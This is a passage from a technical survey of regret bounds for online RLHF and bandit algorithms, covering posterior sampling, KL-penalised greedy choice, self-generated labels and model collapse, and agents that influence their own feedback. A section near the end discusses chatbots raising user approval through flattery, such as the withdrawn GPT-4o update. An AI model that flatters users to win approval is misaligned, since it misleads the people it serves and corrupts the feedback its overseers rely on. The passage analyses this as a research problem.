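Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of d known features, and let e_t be the model's error in round t. Typical proofs show that the sum of squared errors is at most order d ln T, because the comparisons that the model predicts worst also improve it most. Regret adds up the errors rather than their squares. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the sum of the errors is at most √T times the square root of the sum of squares, which gives order √(d T ln T). With 10 features and 100,000 rounds, ignoring constants, the bounds are about 115 for the sum of squared errors and 3,400 for the sum of errors.

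For other kinds of model, the eluder dimension replaces d. It is roughly the length of the longest sequence of comparisons in which each outcome is still uncertain after the earlier ones. For linear rewards it is about d, up to logarithmic factors.

These bounds are consistent with the logarithmic ones. As with ordinary bandits, a √T bound covers every problem in the class, however small the gaps, while the constant in a logarithmic bound grows as the gaps shrink. With many prompts, some will have two responses of almost equal value, so that constant may be too large for the logarithmic bound to be useful. For a problem with clear gaps, the √T bound is weaker, since regret may grow only logarithmically. By itself, the √T bound gives the third grade of guarantee.

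### Posterior sampling for online RLHF

Feng and Fu (2025), in *Thompson Sampling in Online RLHF with General Function Approximation*, prove such a bound for tasks with H steps, such as the turns of a conversation. In each episode, the agent samples from its posterior a value function, which predicts the total reward still to come after each action, and follows the policy that is best under that sample. It also runs the policy from the previous episode, receives feedback on which of the two trajectories is better, and updates the posterior. Regret is the total reward lost by both policies, with no penalty for changing the policy.

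Given the data so far, the function the agent samples and the true function have the same distribution. So the value the agent predicts for its own policy equals, on average, the value of the optimal policy. Its expected regret is therefore the average amount by which it overestimates its own policy's value, and the squared-error argument bounds the total.

The theorem relies on several assumptions:

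- Nature draws the true value function from the agent's prior, and regret is an average over that prior.
- The probability of each label depends on the difference in total reward through a known curve, such as the Bradley-Terry formula.
- The candidate functions include the true one, and remain rich enough when the agent works backwards from the last step to the first.
- The agent can make exact draws from the posterior. Feng and Fu call computing this posterior the bottleneck of their method.

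The proof also enlarges the set of candidates to include everything the posterior could become. This changes little for linear functions. But for a finite set of candidates, T binary labels can produce 2^T different histories, so the logarithm of the enlarged set's size can grow in proportion to T. Feng and Fu acknowledge that the regret bound may then be linear in T.

Another problem is the factor κ, the reciprocal of the lowest slope of the curve that maps reward differences to win probabilities. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a response that is better by 5 wins 99.3% of comparisons, and one that is better by 6 wins hardly more often, so it is hard to estimate the size of the difference from the labels. Feng and Fu mistakenly give κ = 2 for this model. The curve's slope is never above 1/4, so κ is at least 4. Wu and Sun (2024), in *Making RL with Preference-Based Feedback Efficient via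 Randomization*, give the correct value, 2 + exp(H) + exp(−H), when each of H steps has a reward between 0 and 1.

κ is about 5 for a single step and about 22,000 for ten steps. With κ at 22,000 and the complexity terms and hidden constant set to 1, Feng and Fu's bound falls below the largest possible regret only after more than ten billion episodes.

### Adding noise and choosing when to ask

Wu and Sun's main algorithm avoids the need for a prior. It covers tasks in which both the rewards and the transitions between states are linear in d known features. In each round the agent:

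1. fits the reward to all the preference labels so far;
2. adds Gaussian noise to the fitted weights, with more noise in directions where it has little data;
3. works out the value of each action from the last step to the first, again adding noise and limiting estimates that are very uncertain;
4. follows the resulting policy once and the previous round's policy once;
5. draws pairs of random reward models, and asks for a label only if they disagree by more than a threshold ε, on average, about the difference between the two trajectories.

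The noisy weights act like a draw from an approximate posterior. The guarantee holds with high probability on every problem in the class. Like Feng and Fu's guarantee, it applies to reward without a penalty.

Raising the threshold ε reduces the bound on labels but increases the bound on regret. If ε = T^(−b), for some b up to 1/2, regret is at most of order T^(1−b) and the agent asks for at most order T^(2b) labels, ignoring other factors. With b = 1/2, regret is of order √T, but the agent may ask for a label in every round. With b = 1/4 and 100,000 rounds, the bounds are on the order of 300 labels and a regret of 5,600. Wu and Sun call this trade-off near-optimal. But the omitted factors are large. One term in the regret bound is proportional to d^8.5, where d is the number of features, and this exceeds 300 million for ten features. Experiments with language models give a better idea of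 how many labels such methods can save.

For nonlinear models, Wu and Sun propose a Thompson Sampling algorithm that draws both a reward model and a transition model from their posteriors. It achieves a similar trade-off between regret and the number of labels, both averaged over the prior. They contrast it with Novoseller and colleagues (2020), who studied posterior sampling from trajectory preferences for small tables of states and actions and gave only an asymptotic analysis.

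Wu and Sun's main algorithm and Feng and Fu's both compare a trajectory from the latest policy with one from the previous policy. If both trajectories came from a single policy that was becoming deterministic, they would be nearly identical, and the label would contain little information. A dueling agent that keeps matching an arm against itself has the same problem.

### Greedy choice with a penalty

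In practice, RLHF usually includes a penalty that keeps the new policy close to a reference policy, typically the language model as it was before this stage of training. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, study the objective

expected reward − KL(policy, reference) / η,

where a higher η means a weaker penalty. The policy that maximises it gives each response a probability proportional to its probability under the reference times exp(η × reward).

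The algorithm uses no uncertainty bonus and no posterior draws. In each round, it samples one response from the current policy and one from the reference, gets a label for which is better, refits the reward model, and switches to the policy that would be optimal if the fit were correct. The regret of the current policy, measured *with* the penalty, is at most of order exp(η) × d ln T, where d is the eluder dimension. The class of candidate models must include the true one, and the main theorem also assumes that the class is finite.

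One way the penalty helps is by making every candidate policy explore. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the optimal policy for any reward model gives each response between exp(−η) and exp(η) times its reference probability, so every response the reference policy can produce keeps a nonzero probability.

Second, the penalty makes small errors in the reward model matter much less. Suppose the reference policy chooses A and B equally often, their rewards are 0.9 and 0.8, and η = 1. The optimal policy then chooses A 52.5% of the time. If the agent wrongly thinks the two rewards are equal, it chooses A 50% of the time and loses 0.00125 per round in the penalised objective. If it reverses the rewards, its error about the gap is twice as large and it loses about 0.005, four times as much. Regret therefore depends on the sum of the squared errors, which is of order d ln T, and the step that introduces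 √T disappears. Without the penalty, an agent that reversed the rewards would always choose B and lose 0.1 per round.

However, the optimal policy for the penalised objective still plays B. The table shows how much less true reward this policy earns than always playing A.

| η | How often the optimal policy plays B | True reward lost over 100,000 rounds | exp(η) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.5% | 4,750 | 2.7 |
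| 10 | 26.9% | 2,690 | 22,000 |
| 50 | 0.7% | 67 | 5 × 10²¹ |
| 100 | 0.005% | 0.5 | 3 × 10⁴³ |

A strong penalty keeps the theorem's bound low, but an agent with no penalised regret can still lose nearly half the maximum true reward. Weakening the penalty brings the objective closer to true reward, but the factor exp(η) then makes the bound too large to be useful. Li and Yan (2025) note in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* that OpenAI reported an optimal penalty weight of about 0.01 to 0.02 for InstructGPT, an early RLHF model. This corresponds to η between 50 and 100, although the reward scales may differ.

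The regret also leaves out the second response, which always comes from the reference. If users received both responses, the reference would lose an average of 0.05 per round in the example. When regret is averaged over the two responses, as in a dueling bandit, this loss alone adds 2,500 to the regret over 100,000 rounds.

Wu and colleagues prove a similar result for preferences that do not come from a single reward, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. In their simulations with six possible responses and η = 1, greedy choice had slightly higher regret than methods with an optimism bonus. Their work shows that penalised regret can grow logarithmically without deliberate exploration, but not that a greedy agent has low true regret.

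### When optimism avoids the best response

Other algorithms do explore deliberately, but some explore the wrong comparisons. Value-incentivised preference optimisation (VPO) fits a reward model to the labels, with a bonus for models under which a high reward is achievable. People's choices reveal only differences in reward, so VPO measures that reward relative to a fixed calibration policy. It then draws both responses from the optimal policy for the fitted model.

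Li and Yan construct an example with three responses, one with reward 1 and two with reward 0. The reference policy picks each equally often, and the calibration policy mostly picks the best response. With probability 4/9, the first comparison leaves out the best response. The labels then contain no information about it, and the bonus is highest when the best response's estimated reward is 0 and another response's is r_max, the maximum possible. The new policy picks the best response with probability at most exp(−η r_max), so the next comparison almost certainly leaves it out again and its estimated reward doesn't change.

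With probability at least 0.16, VPO loses at least 0.5 per round in this way until about round exp(η r_max)/2. If η r_max is 12.3 or more, the loss lasts for all 100,000 rounds, and expected regret is at least about 8,000. Regret here includes the penalty, so this failure is separate from the difference between penalised and true reward.

Comparing the new policy with the reference avoids this problem but can cause another. Li and Yan say that exploratory preference optimisation (XPO) and a related method, SELM, sample this way. In their second example, the reference almost always gives a very bad response, and there are two much better ones whose rewards differ by 2. Nearly every comparison is between one of the better responses and the very bad one. The better response wins, so the agent doesn't learn which of the two better responses is best. With probability at least 1/64, it loses at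 least 0.01 per round. If the reference produces the better responses rarely enough, this can last for a number of rounds that grows exponentially with r_max. The guaranteed loss is much smaller than in the first example, but it also grows linearly over that period.

As a remedy, Li and Yan compare the latest policy with the previous one, as the two posterior-sampling methods do, and use the latest policy for calibration. For a single prompt, they prove that penalised regret grows at most like T^((β+1)/(β+2)), where β = 1/η. The exponent is 2/3 for η = 1 and about 0.505 for η = 50. The bound's other factors are polynomial in the number of responses and the range of rewards. They conjecture that avoiding exponential factors requires this kind of slower growth in T.

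The two results from 2025 are compatible, since Wu and colleagues allow for a factor of exp(η) and leave open whether it is necessary. Li and Yan's examples show that some optimistic methods can have an exponentially long delay.

Neither result proves that Thompson Sampling would do better, but it should escape the first trap. If its prior gives each response an independent reward, uniform between 0 and r_max, the agent has no evidence against the best response until it tries that response. The best response will therefore have the highest sampled reward in roughly a third to a half of rounds, and the agent would soon include it in a comparison.

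### Learning while serving users

A deployed model has to learn from the responses it gives to users, so poor responses count as regret even when they are informative. Li, Qian and colleagues analyse this stage in work on one-pass reward modelling. Refitting the reward model on all the labels so far takes longer every round, so the one-pass method makes a single small update from each new comparison and doesn't store the old ones. For rewards that are linear in known features, its regret during deployment grows at most like √T, up to logarithmic factors.

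The labels must come from an outside judge and follow the assumed preference model, as in all the other theorems on comparisons. The extension to circular preferences no longer assumes a single reward, but it still assumes that the judge's probability of preferring one response to another is fixed. If users favour flattery, as the lenient raters did in the earlier example, the agent's regret under the fitted reward can stay within the √T bound while its true regret grows in proportion to T.

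## Proofs for labels the agent supplies itself

The guarantees for noisy labels and comparisons all require at least some labels from outside the agent. If the agent instead draws its labels from its own predictions, Thompson Sampling still settles on one arm efficiently, but the labels contain no information about which arm is better. Expected true regret then grows linearly with T. Adding outside labels corrects the estimates, though sometimes very slowly. Several bandit algorithms do use invented data safely, because they prevent it from counting as evidence for one arm over another.

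### A bandit that the agent imagines

Suppose the agent in the running example starts with ten outside labels per arm, with nine successes for A and eight for B, which happen to match the true rates. With a uniform prior, its posteriors are Beta(10, 2) and Beta(9, 3). After that, it receives no more outside labels. Each time it plays an arm, it generates its own label, drawing 1 with the probability of success it currently predicts for that arm and 0 otherwise. It then adds the label to its counts as if it were real. Training a language model on its own judgements is a messier version of this process.

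The following derivation does not come from a published paper, but each step uses a standard result.

1. *Each arm is a Pólya urn.* Put ten white balls and two black ones in an urn, draw one at random, and return it with another of the same colour. A's invented labels follow this rule exactly. The first is a success with probability 10/12, and if it is, the second is a success with probability 11/13.
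2. *The order of the labels does not affect their probability.* A success followed by a failure has probability 10/12 × 2/13. A failure followed by a success has probability 2/12 × 10/13, which is the same. Sequences with this property are called exchangeable.
3. *The labels look like those of an ordinary arm.* By de Finetti's theorem, an infinite exchangeable sequence of 0s and 1s has the same probabilities as tosses of a coin with a fixed but random success rate. For A's urn, that rate has the distribution Beta(10, 2), which is the agent's own posterior.
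4. *The arms do not interfere with each other.* An arm's next label depends only on that arm's earlier labels, so the result holds however the agent chooses between the arms.

The agent therefore experiences the same thing as it would in a bandit whose two success rates were each drawn once, from Beta(10, 2) and Beta(9, 3) respectively. *Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data* calls such an environment a simulator and uses it to analyse agents that act in the real environment.

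In the imagined bandit, Thompson Sampling's regret grows like ln T for any two unequal rates. Kaufmann and colleagues proved this for a uniform prior. The result extends to these counts because an agent that starts with a uniform prior has a positive chance of reaching exactly them after 20 rounds, and its regret must also be logarithmic from that point on.

However, the arm that is best in the imagined bandit may not be the one that is truly best. The identity linking Beta and binomial distributions gives the probability that A's imagined rate is below x as 11x¹⁰ − 10x¹¹. Averaging this over B's posterior gives

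P(B's imagined rate is higher) = 11 × 0.1241 − 10 × 0.1071 ≈ 0.293.

For example, if the imagined rates are 0.75 for A and 0.85 for B, the agent plays A only about 340 times in 100,000 rounds, and its true regret is nearly 10,000.

### Why regret is exactly linear

Thompson Sampling plays B with the probability it currently assigns to B being the better arm. Labels drawn from the agent's own predictions can raise or lower that probability but do not change it on average. The chance of playing B is therefore 0.293 in every round, and expected true regret is 0.0293 × T, or about 2,930 over 100,000 rounds.

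An agent that stopped learning after the outside labels and kept sampling from the same two posteriors would have the same expected regret as the self-labelling agent. It would lose a little in every run, whereas the self-labelling agent loses almost nothing in about 71% of runs and almost everything in the other 29%. An agent that always played A after the outside labels would do better than either.

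The self-labelling agent cannot detect the problem from its labels. Its predictions would appear well calibrated against the labels, because the labels came from those predictions. Its posteriors would also narrow at the normal rate.

Starting with more outside labels reduces the slope of regret, but not to zero. With 90 successes out of 100 for A and 80 out of 100 for B, the probability that B's imagined rate is higher falls to about 2.5%, and expected regret falls to about 250.

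The result depends on how the agent generates its labels. If it generated each label from the Thompson draw that won the round, the labels would be too optimistic on average, since winning draws tend to be high. If it recorded the prediction itself, as 0.83 of a success and 0.17 of a failure, A's estimate would never move and its posterior would narrow around the current value. The agent would then always settle on whichever arm was ahead after the outside labels. That arm is A in this example, but over all possible results of ten labels per arm, B is ahead 16% of the time and tied with A another 21%.

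### Where the estimates end up

An arm's estimated success rate in the urn is a martingale: its expected value after the next label equals its current value. A bounded martingale converges to a limit, which may be random. *A theoretical basis for model collapse in recursive training* (2025) uses this theorem to study models trained repeatedly on their own output. In the urn, arm A's estimate converges to a random value with mean 0.83 and standard deviation 0.10, and arm B's converges to one with mean 0.75 and standard deviation 0.12.

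*A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) writes the error from repeated training as a sum of steps that average zero if the estimator is unbiased. The steps in the urn shrink because each new label joins a growing record and moves the average less than the one before. If each new batch of labels replaced the old record, the steps would stay large. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) proves that, under such replacement, the estimated mean of Poisson counts eventually falls to zero. Larger batches delay the collapse in proportion to their size. By the same reasoning, an arm's estimated success rate would drift until it reached 0 or 1.

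### Mixing in outside labels

Now suppose that each label comes from outside with probability p. Otherwise, the agent makes it up, with a success probability equal to the share of successes in the arm's record so far. For an arm with true rate μ,

P(next label is 1) = pμ + (1 − p) × (share of 1s so far).

*A complete characterization of a correlated Bernoulli process* (González-Navarrete, Lambert and Vázquez Guevara, 2024) proves that the share of 1s converges to μ for any p above 0, even if only 1% of labels come from outside.

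The speed depends on whether p is above or below one half. Suppose the record contains D more successes than it should after n labels. The excess makes future invented labels more optimistic, so on average it grows by a factor of 1 + (1 − p)/n with the next label. Over time, an early excess grows like n^(1−p), while the ordinary randomness of new labels adds an error of order √n. Dividing by n gives the error in the estimated rate:

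- If p is above one half, the randomness of new labels dominates. The error shrinks like 1/√n, as usual, but its variance is 1/(2p − 1) times what the posterior reports.
- If p equals one half, the variance exceeds the reported one by a factor of about ln n.
- If p is below one half, early errors dominate, and the error shrinks only like n^(−p).

*Phase Transitions for Random Least Common Multiples with Memory* (2026), a number theory paper, uses the same process and the same three regimes. It notes that the limiting error in the slow regime is not Gaussian, so the usual confidence intervals would have the wrong shape as well as width.

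The table applies these results to arm B after 10,000 labels, when the posterior's standard error is 0.004. The figures follow from the exact variance of the process, assuming the first label comes from outside the agent.

| Share of outside labels, p | True standard error | True variance / reported variance | The same ratio in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.005 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
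| 0.6 | 0.008 | 4.3 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 0.013 | 9.8 | grows like ln n |
| 0.2 | 0.086 | 467 | grows like n^0.6 |

With 20% outside labels, the standard error is almost as large as the gap between the arms, and halving the error takes 32 times as many labels instead of the usual four times.

An agent that can tell the two kinds of label apart should discard its own, because they make the estimate worse than having no label at all. It would then have about pn clean labels, and its estimate would have 1/p times the error variance of one from n clean labels. For p = 0.8 this factor is 1.25, compared with 1.67 for the mixture. For p = 0.6 it is 1.67, compared with 5.

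### From estimates to regret

The results on mixtures describe the estimate for a single arm, and extending them to regret is only heuristic. As a first guess, the agent needs more plays of B in proportion to the extra variance. The leading term of regret over 100,000 rounds would then rise from 26 to about 43 for p = 0.8, and to about 130 for p = 0.6.

That guess is probably too optimistic, because the agent does not account for its posterior being too narrow. Fan and Glynn's work on correlated rewards suggests looking at runs of failures. If all of A's labels so far are failures, every label the agent invents for A is also a failure. Only an outside label can be a success, so A's next label is a failure with probability 1 − 0.9p. This is 0.28 for p = 0.8 and 0.46 for p = 0.6, compared with 0.1 when all labels are real.

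After n failures in a row, the agent neglects A for roughly 5ⁿ rounds, as in the earlier example of an unlucky start. The tail exponent is then about −0.79 for p = 0.8 and −0.48 for p = 0.6. Both are above the critical value of −1, so expected plays of B grow at least about as fast as T^0.21 and T^0.52, respectively. An initial stock of outside labels makes such runs much rarer but does not change these powers of T.

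By this calculation, regret stops being logarithmic once the agent supplies more than about 11% of the labels. As p falls to 0, the power rises to 1, which agrees with the urn's linear regret. The effect may still be small at realistic horizons. At 100,000 rounds, T^0.21 is only about 11 and T^0.52 is about 390, compared with about 259 plays of B from ordinary exploration. The constants multiplying these powers are unknown.

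Widening the posterior by a fixed factor could compensate when p is above one half, but not when it is below one half, because the ratio of true to reported variance then keeps growing.

### Invented labels that make the agent explore

Some algorithms add invented labels to the record on purpose. Kveton, Szepesvári and colleagues (2018), in *Garbage In, Reward Out*, propose one called Giro:

1. Play each arm once.
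2. After every real label, add a invented successes and a invented failures to that arm's record, where a is a fixed number such as 1.
3. In each round, resample every arm's record with replacement, keeping its size the same.
4. Play the arm with the highest average in its resampled record.

The agent resamples each arm's record instead of drawing from a posterior. The invented labels give every arm some chance of a high average. Without them, a record containing only failures would always have a resampled average of 0, so if A's first label is a failure, the agent may never play A again. Kveton and colleagues prove that resampling without invented labels has linear regret, at least 500 over 100,000 rounds in the running example.

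With a = 1, two thirds of Giro's record is invented, a larger share than in the mixtures with p = 0.8 or 0.6. But the invented labels are always half successes and half failures, whatever the agent believes about the arm. A's average tends to (0.9 + 1)/3 ≈ 0.63 and B's to (0.8 + 1)/3 = 0.60. The gap shrinks to a third of its original size, but A stays ahead, and unlike in the urn, an early mistake does not produce more labels like it.

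When a exceeds about 0.71, Giro's regret on Bernoulli bandits is at most of order ln T/Δ for each bad arm. The proven constant includes a factor of e²⁴ when a = 1, so the theorem shows only how regret grows. In simulations with ten arms and 10,000 rounds, Giro had lower regret than UCB1 on every problem class tested.

*Perturbed-History Exploration in Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kveton, Szepesvári and colleagues, 2019) simplifies the idea. In each round, the agent tosses a fixed number *a* of fair coins for every real label an arm has, and adds the results to the arm's successes and failures. It then plays the arm with the highest average, stores the real label it receives and discards the coin tosses.

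Suppose A has failed in each of its first three plays, B has a long record, and a = 2. A then gets six coin tosses. If they all come up heads, its average is 6/9, or 0.67, which beats B's average of about 0.60. This happens once in 64 rounds, whereas Thompson Sampling would take about 625 rounds to try A again.

For a above 2, regret is at most of order ln T/Δ for each bad arm, and at most of order √(KT ln T) for K arms whatever the gaps. Kveton and colleagues argue informally that any a above 1 is enough for sublinear regret, but the running example contradicts this. If A has only failed, its average can reach at most a/(a + 1), while B's average is close to (0.8 + a/2)/(a + 1). A's average can therefore exceed B's only if a is above 1.6. With a smaller value, a few early failures can stop the agent from ever choosing A again. A value above 2 prevents this for every possible success rate.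 In Kveton and colleagues' simulations, which used success rates between 0.25 and 0.75, the algorithm was competitive with Thompson Sampling at a = 1.1 and had linear regret at a = 0.5.

The method also works when arms share features. *Perturbed-History Exploration in Stochastic Linear Bandits* (2019) proves a regret bound of order d√T for d features, up to logarithmic factors.

### Predictions that reduce variance

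Developers may also have a model that predicts rewards cheaply but with an unknown bias. Ji, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Armed Bandits With Machine Learning-Generated Surrogate Rewards*, show how to use its predictions without trusting them. Their algorithm, MLA-UCB, starts with a pool of predictions for each arm, made before the bandit begins. Each play then gives both a real reward and a prediction for the same case. The agent estimates an arm's mean as

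average real reward − λ × (average prediction for the plays − average prediction in the pool).

It chooses λ from the data to make the estimate as precise as possible, adds an upper confidence bonus, and plays the arm with the highest total.

If the model overrates B by 0.15, both average predictions are 0.15 too high, and the error cancels when one is subtracted from the other. The difference between them shows whether the cases in which the agent played B were unusually easy or hard. If the predictions average 0.97 for those cases and 0.95 in the pool, those cases were probably easier than usual, so the agent lowers its estimate by 0.02λ.

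For Gaussian rewards with variance σ², and a correlation of ρ between prediction and reward, regret is at most

Σ 2Δ ln T / ln(1 + Δ²/(σ²(1 − ρ²))),

plus a term of order (ln T)^(5/6), with the sum over the bad arms. For simplicity, this formula gives every arm the same variance and correlation. Ji and colleagues prove a matching lower bound, so the constant is optimal. The pool needs only about (ln T)^(4/3) predictions per arm, up to a constant. With σ = 0.4 and a gap of 0.1, the leading term over 100,000 rounds is 38 if the predictions are useless and 14 if their correlation with the rewards is 0.8.

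MLA-UCB avoids the urn problem because every play still brings a real reward, and the predictions only adjust for which cases happened to come up. The proof also assumes that the predictions for the plays and those in the pool come from the same distribution. Retraining the predictor on the agent's results may break this assumption, because the pool and the new predictions would then come from different models.

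Storing predictions as rewards is riskier. Pershin, Golovanov and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration-Gated LLM Pseudo-Observations for Online Contextual Bandits*, ask a language model after each round what the unplayed arms would have earned. They add each answer to the record as a fraction w of a real observation. With n real observations and m predictions that are all too high by b, the estimate is too high by roughly

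b × mw / (n + mw).

An efficient agent rarely plays a bad arm, so predictions soon make up most of that arm's record. If the agent has played B 259 times in 100,000 rounds and w is 0.1, B's estimate includes about 97% of the language model's bias.

Pershin and colleagues recommend reducing w over time, but their claim that a weight that fades to zero restores the standard regret bound in the long run is too optimistic for some of the schedules they consider. If w shrinks like 1/t, the total weight of the predictions grows like ln T, as does the number of times an optimal agent actually plays a bad arm, so the bias need not disappear. If w shrinks exponentially, the total stays finite and real observations eventually outweigh it.

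Their experiments ran each method only once, for 100 rounds, so they are weak evidence. On news recommendation, predictions from a prompt written for the task reduced regret from 32 to 26, while a generic prompt raised it to 35. On a task of deciding which mushrooms to eat, the predictions increased regret from 265 to 295, or to 365 when the prompt also described the mushrooms' features.

### Imagining the missing outcomes

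Thompson Sampling can itself run on invented outcomes. *Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data* treats uncertainty about an arm as uncertainty about results the agent has not yet seen. The agent needs a sequence model, trained on earlier tasks, that predicts an arm's next result from its previous ones. It keeps a table with a row for each arm and a column for each round, and in every round it:

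1. fills each gap in the table with a random outcome from the sequence model, given the real results and the outcomes already generated for that arm;
2. plays the arm with the highest average in the completed table;
3. discards everything it generated and records the one real result.

For a Bernoulli arm with a Beta posterior, the first step is exactly the Pólya urn. Starting from ten white balls and two black ones, the agent runs A's urn forward until the row is full. By de Finetti's theorem, the row's average is approximately a draw from Beta(10, 2), so the procedure is ordinary Thompson Sampling. The invented labels cause linear regret when the agent keeps them, but they do no harm here because it deletes them after using them for one decision.

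The agent has to generate the whole row of outcomes for each arm. If it generated only one outcome per arm, it would be simulating payouts, a common mistake that Russo and colleagues warn against.

With an accurate sequence model and K arms, regret over T rounds is at most √(KT ln K / 2), averaged over the tasks the model describes. For two arms and 100,000 rounds, this is about 263. *Contextual Thompson Sampling via Generation of Missing Data* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to problems where each round brings new information, such as a reader's history. The agent fits a policy to the completed data and follows it for one round. With two actions, regret is at most of order √(dT ln T), where the VC dimension d measures how flexible the policies are.

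An inaccurate sequence model adds a penalty to the bound on regret per round, and this penalty does not shrink over time. For two arms, it is the square root of the model's excess prediction loss, which is the model's KL divergence from the true process over an arm's whole sequence of results. With an excess loss of 0.0001, the bound therefore allows 1,000 more regret over 100,000 rounds. Discarding the generated outcomes keeps the model's mistakes out of the record, but those mistakes can still affect which arms the agent tries.

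## Proofs for feedback the agent can influence

Even when people supply every label, the agent can distort the data by changing what those people approve of. A chatbot can do this through flattery, as happened in laboratory training on user approval and in the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025. Thompson Sampling assumes that each arm's success rate is fixed. If the rate instead rises as the agent plays the arm more, the agent can settle on a worse arm, and its true regret then grows in proportion to T. Part of the guarantee still holds if people's reactions fade quickly, or if the agent's influence shifts all ratings by the same amount.

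### An arm that people get used to

Suppose people approve of A's answers 90% of the time, whatever the agent does. They approve of B's answers 80% of the time, plus 15 percentage points times B's share of past plays. The true values are still 0.9 and 0.8, so the extra approval comes from habit, not from better answers. B's approval rate exceeds A's once B has more than two thirds of the plays.

An agent that mostly plays A keeps B's approval near 80%, and one that mostly plays B raises it towards 95%. Either pattern sustains itself, and early luck determines which one develops. The early evidence is also weak, because while the agent plays both arms equally often, B's approval is 87.5% and each play of B gives only about a fourteenth of the evidence it would give at a fixed 80%.

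Bad starts also last longer. In the original bandit, the agent waited about 625 rounds to try A again after three early failures. Here B's estimate climbs towards 0.95 during the wait, and a draw from A's posterior exceeds 0.95 only about once in 160,000 rounds. Trying A again also no longer corrects the mistake, because by then people approve of B more often than A. With approval rates of 0.90 for A and 0.95 for B, the Lai-Robbins formula gives about 560 plays of A in 100,000 rounds, so true regret is more than 9,900. A run has a fixed positive probability of ending this way, so expected true regret grows linearly.

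### Policy regret

Regret compares the agent with the best fixed arm, but when the agent can influence its feedback, it is unclear how well a fixed arm would have done. The usual definition keeps the actual history and swaps in the fixed arm one round at a time. If the agent had always played that arm, the people giving feedback would have experienced a different history. In *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) object that the usual comparison describes an impossible situation, in which others react to the agent's real choices while it secretly makes different ones.

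They propose policy regret instead. Let ℓ_t(x₁, …, x_t) be the loss in round t after the choices x₁ to x_t, and let X₁, X₂, … be the agent's actual choices. Then

usual regret = E[Σ ℓ_t(X₁, …, X_t)] − min over y of E[Σ ℓ_t(X₁, …, X_{t−1}, y)],

policy regret = E[Σ ℓ_t(X₁, …, X_t)] − min over y of E[Σ ℓ_t(y, …, y)].

The two are equal if earlier choices do not affect later losses. In the example, they differ from each other and from true regret. The table shows all three over 100,000 rounds.

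| Agent settles on | Usual regret, in approvals | Policy regret, in approvals | True regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | close to 0 | about 5,000 | close to 0 |
| B | close to 0 | close to 0 | close to 10,000 |

Always playing B would earn about 95,000 approvals, and always playing A would earn 90,000. Policy regret therefore penalises an agent for playing A, even though A gives the better answers. It accounts for how the agent's choices affect later feedback, but it still counts approvals, so it is a good target only if approval tracks what people care about.

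A worse flaw is that an algorithm can keep failing and still have bounded regret by the usual measure. Arora and colleagues describe one that finds an action that makes every action fail in the next round, then keeps repeating it. Its regret stays bounded because any other action would have failed too.

### Unlimited and limited memory

No agent can guarantee sublinear policy regret if a single choice can have permanent consequences. Arora and colleagues prove this with a construction in which the agent plays an arm y in round 1 with positive probability p. Every arm has a loss of 0 in round 1. From round 2 on, every arm has a loss of 1 if the agent started with y, and 0 otherwise. The agent's expected loss over T rounds is p(T − 1), but it would have lost nothing by playing any other arm throughout. An agent that uses a fair coin toss to decide whether to start with y therefore has a policy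 regret of about 50,000 over 100,000 rounds, while its usual regret is 0. *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (2024) proves a lower bound in the same way for games with changing states.

Sublinear policy regret is possible if losses depend only on the current choice and the m choices before it. Arora and colleagues take an existing bandit algorithm, make it keep each chosen arm for τ rounds, and give it the average loss of the batch as a single observation. If the original algorithm's regret over J rounds is at most R(J), the policy regret of the batched version is at most

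τ R(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ.

Longer batches shrink the middle term, which covers the rounds still affected by the previous batch, but they leave the algorithm fewer decisions to learn from. With EXP3, an algorithm that has a regret bound for arbitrary sequences of losses, the best batch length for k arms gives a bound of order (m + 1)(k ln k)^(1/3) T^(2/3). For two arms, 100,000 rounds and m = 1, the batches last about 22 rounds and the leading term is about 9,200. This is almost uninformative for the running example, where the worst possible agent loses 10,000.

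A simple adaptation of Thompson Sampling works if people respond by a fixed rule, although the theorems on it do not cover arbitrary losses. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) assumes a rule under which the response settles once the agent has repeated the same policy m times. If the agent plays each chosen arm for a batch of m + 1 rounds and records only the last label, every recorded label for an arm has the same success rate, whatever the agent did before. Kaufmann and colleagues' theorem therefore applies to the recorded labels, and the number of batches in which the agent plays the worse arm grows like ln T.

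With m = 10 and settled rates of 0.9 and 0.8, the formula gives about 205 batches of B over 100,000 rounds, or 2,260 plays. These plays lose about 226 in expected reward, compared with 26 in the original bandit, and each batch of B can also affect the next ten rounds. Policy regret is still logarithmic, which is the second grade of guarantee, but the agent has to know an upper limit on how long people remember. The example with habit has no such limit, because B's share counts every past play. After 1,000 rounds of B alone, the agent needs 500 rounds of A to bring B's share down to two thirds.

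### Audiences that follow the content

An agent can also change its feedback by attracting different people, even if nobody's preferences change. For example, a news site that publishes liberal articles tends to gain liberal readers. *Bandit Learning with Positive Externalities* (Shah, Blanchet and Johari, 2018) models this with users who each like some arms and give no reward for the others. The probability that the next user likes arm a is proportional to (θ_a + S_a)^α, where θ_a is the arm's initial popularity, S_a is its number of successes so far, and α is the strength of the effect. Regret compares the agent with one that always plays the best arm and attracts its own audience, so it is a form of policy regret.

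| Strength α | Lowest possible growth of regret | UCB | Random exploration, then commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ln T | ln T | ln T |
| between 0 and 1 | T^(1−α) (ln T)^α | T | at least T^(1−α) (ln T)^(α/(1−α)) |
| 1 | (ln T)² | T | at least a power of T |
| above 1 | (ln T)^α | T | T |

For α = 1, the square in (ln T)² comes from the lasting effect of exploration. To identify the best arm, the agent needs about ln T successes on each arm. The successes on bad arms keep attracting users who like those arms. Even if the agent plays only the best arm from then on, a fraction of roughly (ln T)/t of the users in round t like other arms, and these fractions add up to order (ln T)².

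UCB fails because it tries a neglected arm at ever longer intervals, and a smaller share of the audience likes that arm each time. With positive probability, the best arm never has a success.

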